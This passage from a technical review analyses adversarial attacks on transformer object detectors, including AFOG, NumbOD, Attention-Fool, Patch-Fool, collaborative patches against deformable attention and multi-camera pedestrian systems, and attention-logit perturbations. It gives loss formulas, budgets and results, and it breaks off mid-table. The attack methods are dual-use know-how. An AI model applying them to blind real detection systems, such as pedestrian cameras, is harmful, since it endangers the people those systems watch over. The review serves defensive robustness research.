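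Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ + α_P · sign(∂L/∂Pₖ)

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ + α_A · norm(∂L/∂Aₖ),

where norm rescales the gradient. The paper's equations add the gradients, as here, while its pseudocode subtracts them. Adding them is the version that fits the stated aim of maximising the loss.

Yahn and colleagues used 10 steps and a budget of 8/255. They set α_A to 0.1, which worked best on the three detectors where they compared values. Jayasundara and colleagues, who follow the same setup, give a step size of 2/255 for the perturbation.

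The chain rule shows what the map does. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed image. Leaving the projection aside,

∂L/∂P = A ⊙ g and ∂L/∂A = P ⊙ g.

As long as A is positive, the first gradient has the same sign as g, so P moves in the same direction as in PGD. The second gradient is positive wherever P and g have the same sign, that is, where the perturbation already pushes the pixel in a harmful direction. A grows at those pixels and shrinks elsewhere.

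For example, a pixel in the dog's fur might have a red value of 120, a starting P of 5 and a positive g. P rises to 7, and A also rises, say to 1.1. The new red value is 120 + 1.1 × 7 = 127.7, compared with 127 under PGD. At another pixel, P starts at −5 and g is again positive. P rises to −3, but A falls, say to 0.9, so the perturbation is −2.7 instead of −3. In both cases the map moves the pixel slightly further in the harmful direction than PGD would. The projection still limits every change to 8 levels.

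In the examples that Yahn and colleagues show, the map first emphasises the main objects and then spreads to their surroundings, sometimes to unexpected places such as the sky above a boat. AFOG also changes areas that the map doesn't emphasise. On DETR-R50, it altered about 97 percent of pixels, by 4.4 levels on average.

### The vanishing and fabrication modes

AFOG has two variants that each target a particular kind of error, much as the modes of TOG do. AFOG-V is designed to make all objects vanish from the detector's output. It replaces the detections on the clean image with an empty list and moves the output towards that list.

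In DETR, an empty list means that the correct answer for all 100 object queries is "no object". There are no true boxes to compare with, so the box loss disappears. Apart from a constant weight, the attacker is left to raise

L_V = Σ_q log p_q(no object),

where p_q is the probability that query q assigns to "no object". A query that has found the dog might assign it a probability of 0.02 and contribute −3.9 to the sum. An idle query with a probability of 0.99 contributes only −0.01. The gradient with respect to the raw "no object" score is 1 − p_q, or 0.98 for the first query and 0.01 for the second. The attack therefore concentrates on the queries that have found something, just as TOG's vanishing mode concentrates on candidates with high objectness.

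AFOG-F fabricates objects. It takes all of the detector's predictions on the clean image, including low-confidence ones that a user would normally discard, and sets their confidence to 1. The attacker then perturbs the image to move the detector's output towards this list. In the examples, AFOG-F produced many false boxes, but some correct ones remained, including a person at the centre of one image. Its mAP scores may understate the harm to a system that acts on every confident detection.

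### Results on twelve transformer detectors

Yahn and colleagues computed all three attacks separately on each of twelve detectors. The next table gives the mAP on COCO. Among the backbones, ConvNeXt and InternImage are convolutional networks, ViTDet and EVA are based on plain vision transformers, and FocalNet replaces self-attention with another way of combining information across positions.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F |
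|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DETR | ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Deformable DETR | ResNet-50 | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| AlignDETR | ResNet-50 | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO | ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| DINO | ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
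| DINO | InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| DINO | FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| DINO | EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | Swin-L | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

If an attacker runs all three versions and keeps the most damaging one for each detector, every detector falls to 5.1 mAP or lower. Random noise with the same budget has almost no effect. Jayasundara and colleagues measured 39.9 mAP for DETR-R50 and 56.2 mAP for DINO-Swin-L under such noise, so the damage depends on the direction of the perturbation.

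DINO-Swin-L lost 15 to 40 percent of its mAP on adversarial images that OSFD generated using other detectors. AFOG perturbations computed on DINO-Swin-L itself removed 87 percent, and AFOG-V removed 96 percent. The detector's resistance to transferred perturbations is therefore a poor indicator of its resistance to an attacker who has its gradients.

The seven DINO detectors in the table can also be compared by backbone, although the backbones differ in size and pre-training as well as design. AFOG was most effective on ViTDet, a transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, leaving each with about 7 percent of its clean score. Swin-L, a transformer, and InternImage, a convolutional network, both kept about 13 percent. EVA, which has over a billion parameters, kept 20 percent. These results give no sign that a transformer backbone protects a detector better than a convolutional one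 when the attacker has full access.

AlignDETR and DETA look like exceptions under plain AFOG. DETA kept 41 percent of its score, while DINO with the same type of backbone kept 13 percent. AlignDETR kept 35 percent, compared with 11 percent for DINO-R50. The way the detectors learn might explain these gaps, which are hard to attribute to the backbone. AlignDETR's training loss accounts for the overlap between predicted and true boxes. DETA goes back to assigning predictions to objects by overlap and removes duplicates with NMS.

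Neither detector resists the other two modes, which reduced both to below 5 mAP with the same budget and number of steps. Plain AFOG probably raises the loss on these two detectors in ways that do little harm to their detections. If Yahn and colleagues had tested only the plain attack, DETA would have seemed by far the most robust of the twelve detectors.

AFOG-V was stronger than plain AFOG on every detector except DETR-R50, often by a wide margin, though the two were nearly equal on DETR-R101. DETR-R50 and DETR-R101 are the only detectors in the table with dense attention, but they also score classes differently from the others, so the type of attention may not explain these results. Jayasundara and colleagues compare their attack on the encoder's attention with plain AFOG only, which is weaker than AFOG-V on most of these detectors.

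The attack takes longer on larger models. Ten steps took about 1.5 seconds per image on DETR-R50, 7 seconds on DINO-Swin-L and 54 seconds on DINO with EVA. All of these times are short enough for preparing images in advance but too long for altering live video.

### How much the learned map adds

Yahn and colleagues report that AFOG improves on GHFD, the next strongest attack on a Swin detector, by 82.7 percent. AFOG leaves 7.3 mAP and GHFD leaves 42.3. AFOG used the victim's own gradients, while GHFD generated its perturbations on a Faster R-CNN surrogate, so most of this difference may come from access to the victim rather than from the method. The comparison is also uncertain because it is unclear which detector the older Swin results refer to.

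The rival attacks on DETR-R50 are not much better as a basis for comparison. Yahn and colleagues list EBAD (34.9 mAP), OATB (26.6) and an adversarial patch (21.0) among the attacks on the victim itself. However, EBAD builds its perturbations on surrogate models, the title of the OATB paper describes that attack as transfer-based, and results for patches aren't comparable with those for whole-image perturbations.

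The table of rival attacks omits the natural baseline, PGD on the detector's own loss. Nazeri and colleagues had already reduced DETR-R50 to 7.0 mAP with plain PGD on the class labels. AFOG's result is about 3 points lower, with a perturbation budget of 8 levels compared with 10 for PGD.

In an ablation, Yahn and colleagues ran AFOG with and without its learned map. Without the map, AFOG is essentially PGD on the box and class losses. Adding the map improved the attack by 15.1 percent on average, with the largest gain, 30.6 percent, on DINO with InternImage.

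These percentages refer to the small mAP that remains after the attack. If 7.3 mAP on InternImage is a 30.6 percent improvement, the attack without the map left about 10.5. The gradient attack alone then removed about 46 points from the clean score of 56.9, and the map removed another 3. On DETR-R50, an average improvement would lower mAP from about 4.8 to 4.1. The map helps, but nearly all of AFOG's damage comes from taking ten gradient steps on the victim's detection loss.

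### AFOG on convolutional detectors

Since AFOG needs only a detection loss, Yahn and colleagues could also run it on three convolutional detectors. They used PASCAL VOC and compared AFOG with the untargeted version of TOG, at the same budget:

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | TOG, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.43 | 2.28 | 0.56 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 2.38 | 2.64 |

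The paper's text gives slightly different AFOG scores of 2.62 for YOLOv3 and 2.07 for Faster R-CNN. AFOG is about as strong as TOG here, which supports the claim that it works across architectures. The claim that it beats earlier attacks on Faster R-CNN holds only against TOG's untargeted mode. In Chow and colleagues' tests on a Faster R-CNN with the same clean score, TOG's vanishing and fabrication modes did more damage than AFOG.

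Yahn and colleagues also describe AFOG as less perceptible than earlier attacks, but their measurements are mixed. Its perturbations were smaller overall than TOG's on all three detectors. However, AFOG changed the look of images more as measured by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and was about 0.79 to 0.80 for AFOG and 0.86 to 0.88 for TOG.

### Failures and the encoder's attention

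AFOG doesn't fool the detector on every image. According to Yahn and colleagues, the most common failure is that the detector still finds the central subject, often a person. They trace two such failures on DETR-R50 to the learned map. In one image, the map heavily weighted a distant person at the left edge, and the detector reported many false objects there but kept its main detections. In the other, the map missed a fire hydrant, which the detector still found.

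The failures also differ between detectors. On one photograph of a couch, the attack moved the box on DINO with ViTDet but left the label intact. On DINO with EVA, it changed the label from "couch" to "bed" but not the box. DINO-Swin-L still produced several correct boxes and labels on two of its five sample images. Such failures help explain why mAP does not reach zero, and running the attack for more than ten steps might remove some of them.

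Yahn and colleagues also examined attention inside DETR-R50 during an attack. They chose a point on an elephant and plotted how strongly the last encoder layer linked it to every other position. On the clean image, the attention covered the elephant's shape. By the eighth step of the attack, it had almost no connection to the animal. On other images where the attack failed, the attention kept its structure. Nazeri and colleagues saw a similar effect in a sample image, where the highlighted regions shrank under PGD and C&W and faded most under their own attack.

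These observations show that the detector's attention collapses when AFOG succeeds, but not that the collapse makes the detections fail. The encoder computes its attention weights from the backbone's features, so a perturbation that corrupts those features can make both the attention and the detections fail without one causing the other. Jayasundara and colleagues call the collapse "only a byproduct" of attacking the detection loss. To test whether disrupting attention itself causes detections to fail, an attacker would have to target it directly.

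The AFOG paper goes further and says the attack causes "catastrophic forgetting". The term normally describes a network that loses an old skill because training on new data has changed its parameters. AFOG freezes the detector's parameters and changes only the image, so the detector keeps everything it has learned and still finds the elephant in the clean photograph as well as before.

### The same attack on detectors with the same backbone

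None of these results directly compares transformer and convolutional detectors under full access. Nazeri and colleagues attacked only versions of DETR directly, and Yahn and colleagues used different datasets for the two groups. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) come closer in *NumbOD*, where they ran one attack on nine detectors, most with a ResNet-50 backbone, including Deformable DETR.

NumbOD relies only on the detector's final boxes and class scores. For each object, the attacker selects the predicted boxes that overlap it best. One part of the loss pulls the two corners that define each box towards the top-left corner of the image, so the box shrinks and moves away from its object. A second part lowers the correct class's score and raises the background score. A third part uses a wavelet transform to separate fine texture from coarse shape, and steers the perturbation towards the texture.

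Zhou and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and ran the attack for 50 rounds on 5,000 images from each dataset. The next table gives the mAP at the lenient IoU threshold of 0.50 for six of the detectors, the first five of which are convolutional.

| Detector | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50.98 | 0.38 | 74.45 | 0.54 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 51.28 | 0.27 | 75.09 | 0.22 |
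| RepPoints | 48.99 | 2.25 | 73.68 | 1.35 |
| TOOD | 51.80 | 2.69 | 57.41 | 2.54 |
| VFNet | 51.31 | 5.49 | 73.95 | 1.96 |
| Deformable DETR | 60.79 | 1.69 | 78.51 | 3.22 |

Deformable DETR was about as vulnerable as the convolutional detectors. On COCO, it lost 97 percent of its score, more than VFNet (89 percent) and less than Faster R-CNN (99 percent). On VOC, it lost 96 percent, about the same as TOOD. These detectors all used the same type of backbone, and Deformable DETR's encoder-decoder gave no visible protection against this attack. The scores are so close to zero that a small difference could go unnoticed, and a test with a perturbation budget of 1 or 2 levels would be more sensitive.

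Zhou and colleagues tested the separate parts of the loss only on Faster R-CNN, so it isn't clear that the emphasis on fine texture helps against Deformable DETR. They compared NumbOD with other attacks only on Faster R-CNN and VFNet, so the nearest comparison on Deformable DETR is AFOG-V, which reduced mAP on COCO to 1.5, averaged over all ten IoU thresholds. NumbOD reduced mAP to 1.69 at a threshold of 0.50 and 1.32 at 0.75, so the two attacks probably do similar damage, although AFOG-V needs only 10 steps.

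## Adversarial patches that draw the encoder's attention

AFOG doesn't target attention, so its results can't show whether disrupting attention makes detection fail. Other attacks do target attention, using an adversarial patch often placed far from any object. Dense attention still lets every token attend to the token under the patch. If that token receives most of the attention weight, the token on the dog's ear takes in mostly information about the patch and little about the rest of the dog.

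Lovisotto and colleagues introduced Attention-Fool, the main attack of this kind, in 2022. The patch is designed to make the single key under it match the queries of nearly all tokens in the image.

### How far ahead one key must be

Suppose that, for some query, the patch's key scores s higher than the other 849 keys in the example photograph, and that those 849 all score the same. The softmax then gives the patch the weight

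a = eˢ / (eˢ + 849).

| Lead in score, s | Share of the query's attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 6.7 | about 50% |
| 9 | 91% |
| 11.3 | 99% |

The patch takes half of the attention when eˢ = 849, which is a lead of about 6.7. A lead of 3 gives it almost no attention, while a few points beyond 6.7 give it nearly all. In practice, the other keys do not score equally, and a single high-scoring key increases the lead the patch needs. If one other key already leads the rest by 8, the patch needs a lead of about 8.3 over the rest to reach half. The number of tokens matters less because the required lead grows only logarithmically with it. The DC5 versions of DETR have four times as many tokens, which raises the required lead only from 6.7 to about 8.1.

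An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key divided by √32, or about 5.7. If the attacker moves the key by a vector Δ, the score for query q rises by q · Δ / 5.7. Suppose every query extends 10 units in some shared direction. Moving the key 3.8 units in that direction adds 38 / 5.7, or about 6.7, to every query's score. If the queries pointed in many different directions, the same move would raise some scores and lower others.

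Lovisotto and colleagues found that the queries in trained transformers often lie close together, in a cluster some distance from the keys. To learn what makes this exploitable, they studied a simplified attention layer with random inputs, where the attacker could change only one token. They counted the attack as successful if at least 95 percent of the queries had at least 99 percent of their attention weight on that token. The attack needed a smaller change when the query and key matrices had larger entries, when the vectors were longer, and when the inputs averaged far from zero. The last condition pushes the queries and keys into separate clusters.

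DETR appears to meet the first condition. The product of its query and key matrices can stretch a vector by a factor of 8 to 50, depending on the encoder layer, compared with about 1.3 before training.

### A loss on the scores before the softmax

For one attention head h in layer l, Attention-Fool raises the average score that the patch's key receives:

L_hl = (1/n) Σⱼ B_hl(j, i*), with B = QKᵀ / √d.

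Here n is the number of tokens, j runs over the queries, i* is the token under the patch and B contains the attention logits.

The weights after the softmax determine how much information each token takes from the others, but a loss that uses them has the smallest gradient for queries that do not yet attend to the patch. The derivative of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a). This is about 0.0012 for a key with an equal share among 850, and about 0.00004 if a rival key's score exceeds the others by 10. If the loss uses the score directly, the corresponding derivative is always 1.

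In a sum over all queries and heads, the gradients from those that already attend to the patch outweigh the rest. If the attacker adds a detection loss, its gradient can make the attention term negligible. These differences in size hurt PGD, whereas a gradient that was equally small everywhere wouldn't, because PGD keeps only the sign. An attack on the detection loss alone also has little effect on the attention weights.

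Jayasundara and colleagues later compared computing the attention loss before and after the softmax, using small whole-image perturbations on DETR-R50. An attack designed to even out the attention reduced mAP to 0.97 with the pre-softmax loss and to 7.96 with the post-softmax loss. With a different attention target, the figures were 1.28 and 7.45.

Attention-Fool also combines the losses from many heads and layers, using a smooth maximum, log Σ exp(L_hl), which favours the heads that are easiest to capture. A plain average could reward small changes everywhere without capturing any head. Lovisotto and colleagues also rescale queries and keys to an average length of 1, so that heads with large vectors don't dominate. On ViT-B, a patch trained only on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, reduced accuracy to 13.5 percent. Adding the attention loss lowered this to 5.0 percent with rescaling,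 but raised it to 81.7 percent without.

### Results on DETR

For DETR, Lovisotto and colleagues attacked only the first encoder layer and used the single most affected head. They placed a square patch near the top-left corner of the image, centred 80 pixels from each edge, and ran PGD for 1,000 steps. Their baseline patch was trained with cross-entropy and "no object" as the target, so that the detector misses everything. They ignored any true or predicted box that lay mostly under the patch, so the scores measure the patch's effect on detection elsewhere in the image.

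The next table gives the remaining mAP on 100 COCO images. The largest patch covers less than 0.64 percent of the image and the smallest less than 0.36 percent.

| Patch, in pixels | Loss | DETR-R50 | DETR-R50-DC5 | DETR-R101 | DETR-R101-DC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 53.00 | 54.25 | 54.41 | 56.74 |
| 64 × 64 | Cross-entropy | 34.91 | 17.67 | 31.76 | 34.71 |
| 64 × 64 | Cross-entropy and attention | 21.03 | 7.34 | 2.07 | 4.19 |
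| 64 × 64 | Attention only | 29.52 | 15.03 | 2.05 | 10.18 |
| 56 × 56 | Cross-entropy | 37.74 | 24.13 | 32.06 | 38.28 |
| 56 × 56 | Cross-entropy and attention | 28.19 | 14.68 | 3.30 | 6.82 |
| 56 × 56 | Attention only | 38.14 | 20.18 | 5.60 | 14.27 |
| 48 × 48 | Cross-entropy | 42.08 | 27.69 | 37.89 | 41.32 |
| 48 × 48 | Cross-entropy and attention | 34.88 | 18.94 | 9.80 | 17.05 |
| 48 × 48 | Attention only | 42.19 | 32.60 | 12.85 | 17.55 |

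Adding the attention loss strengthened the patch in all twelve comparisons. On the two ResNet-101 detectors, it cut the remaining score by more than half every time. The ResNet-50 detectors were more resistant, and with the smallest patch, the attention loss alone was no stronger than cross-entropy.

The clean scores are about 11 points higher than DETR's usual ones because the test used a small sample of images. The 21.0 that Yahn and colleagues list for Attention-Fool beside AFOG matches the result for the largest patch on DETR-R50. That patch removed 60 percent of the mAP relative to this sample's clean score of 53.00, though it would seem to have removed only half relative to the 42.1 in their table.

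These experiments help answer the question AFOG left open. The attention-only patch's loss has no term for boxes or classes, yet the patch reduced DETR-R101 to 2.05 mAP, so an attacker can make detection fail by targeting attention alone.

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested how much of the damage came from the one targeted token. In the backbone's output for the patched image, they replaced that token with its counterpart from the clean image. With the largest patch and the combined loss, DETR-R101 recovered from 2.07 to 48.85 mAP and DETR-R50 from 21.03 to 51.85. For patches trained on cross-entropy alone, the same replacement recovered at most about 4 points, because their effect does not depend on that token. The replacement restores the token's value as well as its key, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the attention weight. But one token among more than 600 could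 hardly do this much damage without receiving an unusually large share of the attention.

### Why the backbones differ

When trained with cross-entropy alone, the largest patch lowered DETR-R50's score by 34 percent and DETR-R101's by 42 percent. Adding the attention loss increased these reductions to 60 and 96 percent. The deeper backbone is therefore only slightly more vulnerable to an ordinary patch, but much more vulnerable to one that draws attention to a key.

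Lovisotto and colleagues hypothesize that DETR in general is fragile at the step from the convolutional backbone to the encoder because the backbone can produce very large activations. A large activation under the patch would give a long key vector, and a long key can reach a high score with every query. If ResNet-101 allows larger activations than ResNet-50, that would explain the gap, but the experiments don't compare their activations. One way to test this would be to clip the backbone's output before the encoder and repeat the attack.

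The dilated (DC5) version was more vulnerable than the standard one with ResNet-50 but less vulnerable with ResNet-101, for every patch size and loss in the table. Dilation produces more tokens, so the patch's key competes with more keys for attention, but the patch also covers more positions on the finer feature map. Neither effect explains why the result reverses with the backbone.

These results all come from one patch position, and Lovisotto and colleagues did not run the test on a convolutional detector. A corner patch might also disrupt Faster R-CNN's detections elsewhere in the image, since deep convolutional backbones combine information from large areas. The results show that an attacker can use dense attention to affect distant parts of the image, but they do not establish that DETR is more vulnerable than a convolutional detector.

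### Patch-Fool, the parallel attack on classifiers

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, developed a similar attack at the same time, for ViT-type classifiers only. They choose the location of the patch as well as its content. The attack adds up how much attention each image tile receives in the fifth layer on the clean image and overwrites the most attended one. It then maximises

L = L_CE + α Σ_l Σ_h,j a_lh(j, p),

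where L_CE is the cross-entropy, p is the chosen tile, α is 0.002 and a is the attention weight after the softmax.

Overwriting one of an image's 196 tiles reduced accuracy to 6.3 percent for DeiT-S and 24.0 percent for ResNet-50. These patches were trained on cross-entropy alone and placed by the best method for each network. When Fu and colleagues limited the changes inside the tile to 8 levels, DeiT-S did better than ResNet-50, with 66.8 percent accuracy compared with 51.2 percent. These results fit the idea that transformers cope better than convolutional networks with weak local changes but worse with a strong change in one place.

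The attention term itself contributed little. On DeiT-B it lowered accuracy from 22.1 to 19.0 percent, and only after Fu and colleagues removed the conflicting parts of the gradients. Simply adding the two losses made the patch much weaker, and accuracy rose to 63.5 percent.

Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two attention losses on ViT-B with the same optimiser and a fixed patch position. Accuracy fell to 3.1 percent with cross-entropy alone, 0.1 percent with Attention-Fool and 17.5 percent with the Patch-Fool loss. This agrees with the argument for targeting attention scores before the softmax, but it may also reflect the change from Patch-Fool's original optimiser, since the Patch-Fool loss is sensitive to how the attacker combines its terms.

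### Why one captured key fails under deformable attention

Deformable attention removes the mechanism that Attention-Fool relies on, because each query's sampling points and their weights depend only on the query's own features, not on any key. Changing the features under the patch therefore doesn't directly increase the weight that other tokens give that location. A token whose sampling points all lie elsewhere receives no input from the patch.

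The sampling points also change with the image. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) give this as a second reason why the older attacks fail, since there is no fixed set of locations that all queries read. They proposed a way around both problems in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*. The conference version is *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues, 2025).

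The attack changes the queries. A patch alters the features of the tokens around it, and those features determine where the tokens' sampling points fall. The attacker therefore uses two patches. The source patch shifts the sampling points of nearby tokens towards a second location, where the target patch contains the noise that makes the detector fail.

To train the source patch, the attacker minimises the squared distance between the sampling points and the target,

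L_in = Σ_l,h mean over q, k of ‖p_q + Δp_qk − T_k‖²,

where p_q + Δp_qk is the position of query q's k-th sampling point and T_k is the target location for that point. In one of their examples, the source patch is at pixel (400, 400) and the target patch at (100, 100). A token beside the source patch would normally sample points close to itself, and the loss pulls those points about 300 pixels left and 300 pixels up.

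A second term, as Alam and colleagues define it, rewards higher pre-softmax attention scores for all of a query's sampling points, but the softmax cancels any increase the points share. The distance term probably accounts for most of the attack's effect. Once all 16 of a query's points in a head lie on the target patch, the patch receives all of the query's weight in that head, however the softmax divides it. If only one point reaches the target, its score must exceed the others by ln 15, or about 2.7, to receive half the weight, which is much less than the 6.7 required under dense attention.

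The attacker trains the target patch separately, by raising the detector's own loss.

### Results on Deformable DETR

Alam and colleagues tested the collaborative attack alongside three simpler ones. The inward attack pulls sampling points towards a location that has no target patch, and the outward attack pushes them away from it. The standalone attack uses a single kind of patch that both attracts the sampling points and raises the detection loss. As a baseline, they adapted the attacks on dense attention, mainly Attention-Fool.

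*Adversarial Attention Deficit* (2025) trained its patches on 360 COCO images and tested them on 40 others, with full access to the detector. Its supplement reports a score of about 50 out of 100 on clean images.

| Attack | AP, patches spread evenly | AP, patches at random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted dense-attention attack | 40.5 | 49.0 |
| Inward | 5.5 | 22.1 |
| Outward | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| Standalone | 0.4 | 1.9 |
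| Collaborative | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The main result is an AP of 0 percent with less than 1 percent of the image patched. In the patch-size tests, the patches covered less than 0.4 percent of a 768 by 768 image, and the collaborative attack needed even less. When Alam and colleagues trained a single source pattern for use at all positions, the collaborative attack still reduced AP to between 0.0 and 0.2.

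The inward and outward attacks are the most informative about the mechanism. Neither uses the detection loss or puts noise where the sampling points go. The tokens sample ordinary but wrong parts of the photograph, and the detector still loses most of its score when the patches are spread evenly. Pushing the points away from a location worked better than pulling them towards one. Deformable attention therefore has its own vulnerability, in how it selects sampling locations.

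The second patch's contribution is less clear. The standalone attack came close to zero without a second patch, and the comparison lacks a patch trained only on the detection loss, which would show how much of the damage requires any control over the sampling points. Forty test images are also too few to distinguish 0.1 from 0.4.

The supplement's test of whole-image noise suggests that some of the baselines were weak. Deformable DETR lost no accuracy with a budget of 8/255 and still scored 46.9 with 64/255, whereas AFOG-V reduced the same type of detector to 1.5 mAP with a budget of 8/255. The supplement's noise must have been far from the most damaging possible, and the adapted dense-attention attack may also have been poorly tuned. The way deformable attention computes its weights is stronger evidence than these results that a captured key fails against it.

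### Patches across seven cameras

Alam and colleagues also attacked MVDeTr, a system that locates pedestrians by combining several camera views. It projects the features from every view onto a shared map of the ground, and a deformable transformer then merges them. A query can have sampling points in every view, so a patch in front of one camera can affect the features the system uses from another.

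The test data come from Wildtrack, in which seven cameras record the same public space. The score is MODA (multiple object detection accuracy), which is 1 minus the ratio of errors (missed people plus false alarms) to people present. A MODA of 0 can mean that the system finds nobody, or that it finds half of the people and reports an equal number who aren't there.

In one experiment, Alam and colleagues varied the number of cameras that see patches but kept the total patched area the same. The scores are in percent:

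| Cameras with patches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 72.6 | 68.6 | 61.5 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Collaborative | 63.7 | 51.5 | 24.1 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The collaborative attack lowered the detector's score to 0 only when all seven cameras saw both a source and a target patch. Each patch was 32 by 32 pixels in a 1280 by 720 view. The preprint gives the patched area as 0.1 percent, but that matches one patch per view, and two cover about 0.22 percent.

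Source and target patches don't have to appear in the same view. With target patches in four views and source patches in the other three, MODA fell to 37.5 percent. With target patches in all seven views, source patches in four were enough to bring MODA to 0 in one series, but another series with the same numbers of views ended at 21.4 percent. The two series put the source patches in front of different cameras, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on which views the attacker can reach, or to vary between training runs.

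Alam and colleagues suggest that an attacker could print the patches on a T-shirt, a bag or a tent. Their experiments add the patches digitally, with full knowledge of the model and of where each patch appears in each view. A person walking through the scene would find these conditions hard to arrange.

### Localized Query Attack

Attention-Fool tries to capture the queries of all tokens, including those on sky or road. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* that this is wasteful. Background and object tokens have very different features, so a single patch can hardly match both. Newer detectors also concentrate their queries around objects, so a patch trained to disturb one detector across the whole image may not suit another.

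Their Localized Query Attack, published in March 2026, therefore puts the patch on the object and targets only the tokens inside that object's box. During training, the patch appears at a random position in the box. In tests, it is at the centre, and its side is 0.13 times the box's height. For a standing person whose box is three times as tall as it is wide, the patch covers about 5 percent of the box.

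The encoder loss adds up the attention between patch tokens and object tokens,

L_En = Σⱼ Σᵢ a(x_adv,j , x_obj,i),

and the attacker raises it. In the paper's notation, the first token supplies the query and the second the key. Read literally, the formula makes the patch attend to the object, while the stated aim is to draw the object's attention to the patch, which would need the opposite order.

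Wang, Li and colleagues found that their attack increased attention to object tokens, on average, 4.8 times as much as attention to background tokens. For Patch-Fool, the ratio was 1.3.

The second loss acts on the decoder, which Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool do not attack. In each cross-attention layer, an object query gathers information from the encoder, and the layer adds it to the query's previous vector, called the residual. The patch can influence the information from the encoder but has little effect on the residual. Wang, Li and colleagues found that the output resembles the residual more and more in later decoder layers, so the patch's influence fades.

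They put both contributions into one table, the joint attention matrix J, and scale it so that the shares add up to 1. The attacker then lowers

L_De = log J_residual.

If the residual's share of the output falls from 80 to 60 percent, the encoder's share doubles from 20 to 40 percent. If the patch supplied 5 of the encoder's original 20 points, its share would also double, to 10 percent, provided all encoder tokens gained in proportion. The loss doesn't favour the patch over other encoder tokens, because the attacker can't easily predict which object query will attend to which patch token.

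Two further terms raise the background score and keep the patch smooth, so that it survives being photographed.

Wang, Li and colleagues computed all their patches on DETR but report no score for DETR itself, so the strength of the attack with full access to the model is unknown. Their ablation uses INRIA Person, a pedestrian dataset, and gives the average drop in mAP for the "person" class on five other transformer detectors, at an IoU threshold of 0.50.

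| Patch trained with | Average drop in mAP |
|---|---|
| Background score only (baseline) | 30.11 |
| Decoder loss added | 34.41 |
| Encoder loss added | 51.98 |
| Both losses, equal weights | 38.41 |
| Both losses, adaptive weights | 57.67 |

The encoder loss accounts for most of the improvement. Adding it to the baseline gained about 22 points, while the decoder loss gained 4 on its own and about 6 on top of the encoder loss.

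The weighting matters more than the decoder loss. With equal weights, the two losses together did worse than the encoder loss without the decoder loss. The adaptive scheme gives more weight to whichever loss has fallen least in recent steps. Its weights add up to 10 across three terms, so each is about 3.3 when the losses change slowly, compared with 1 in the equal-weight test. The smoothness term has a weight of 1 in both cases. Much of the gain may therefore come from the smoothness term's lower relative weight, and a test with all three weights fixed at 3.3 would settle this.

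The evidence that targeting only the object helps is also indirect. Patch-Fool, trained on DETR in the same way, caused an average drop of 35.76, but it differs from the new encoder loss in more than the choice of tokens. The comparison omits Attention-Fool, which is the closest competing method because its loss on the scores before the softmax is designed to draw the attention of every query.

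## Small whole-image perturbations that change the encoder's attention

An attacker can also disturb the encoder's attention without a visible patch. In August 2026, Jayasundara and colleagues published an attack that changes each colour value by at most 8 levels and uses no captured token. For every token on a detected object, the attacker computes a false set of attention scores, then perturbs the whole image until the real scores are close to the false ones. Its loss contains only attention scores, whereas AFOG disrupts the encoder's attention only as a side effect.

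### How the attack works

The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker runs the detector on the clean photograph and keeps every detection with a confidence above 0.5. A token counts as an object token if its position lies inside one of these boxes. If the dog's box is 320 by 384 pixels, it covers 10 by 12 positions, or 120 of DETR's 850 tokens.
2. For each object token and each attention head, the attacker records the row of attention logits in one encoder layer, usually the last. In DETR, a row holds 850 scores, one for each key.
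3. A simple rule turns each recorded row into a corrupted target, which stays fixed for the rest of the attack.
4. The attacker uses PGD to change the image so that the detector's logits move towards the targets.

The loss is the mean squared error

L(δ) = (1 / H·|O|·S) Σₕ Σₜ Σₛ ( Zₕₜₛ(x + δ) − Z*ₕₜₛ )²,

where δ is the perturbation, H the number of heads, O the set of object tokens and S the number of keys. Z is a logit on the perturbed image and Z* its target. The dog alone contributes 816,000 squared differences, from 8 heads, 120 tokens and 850 keys.

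The attack uses the same settings as AFOG and computes the gradient from the logits back through the encoder and backbone to the pixels. It needs no human labels and does not use the detector's boxes or classes after the first step. Jayasundara and colleagues did not test whether limiting the loss to object tokens works better than including every token.

### Four corrupted targets

Suppose a token on the dog's ear can attend to only three keys, on the dog's head, the dog's body and the road, with scores of 3, 1 and 0. The next table shows what each rule does to this row.

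| Target | Rule | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean row | – | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| Dispersion | Set every score to 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Re-ranking | Subtract each score from the highest one | 0, 2, 3 | 0.04, 0.26, 0.71 |
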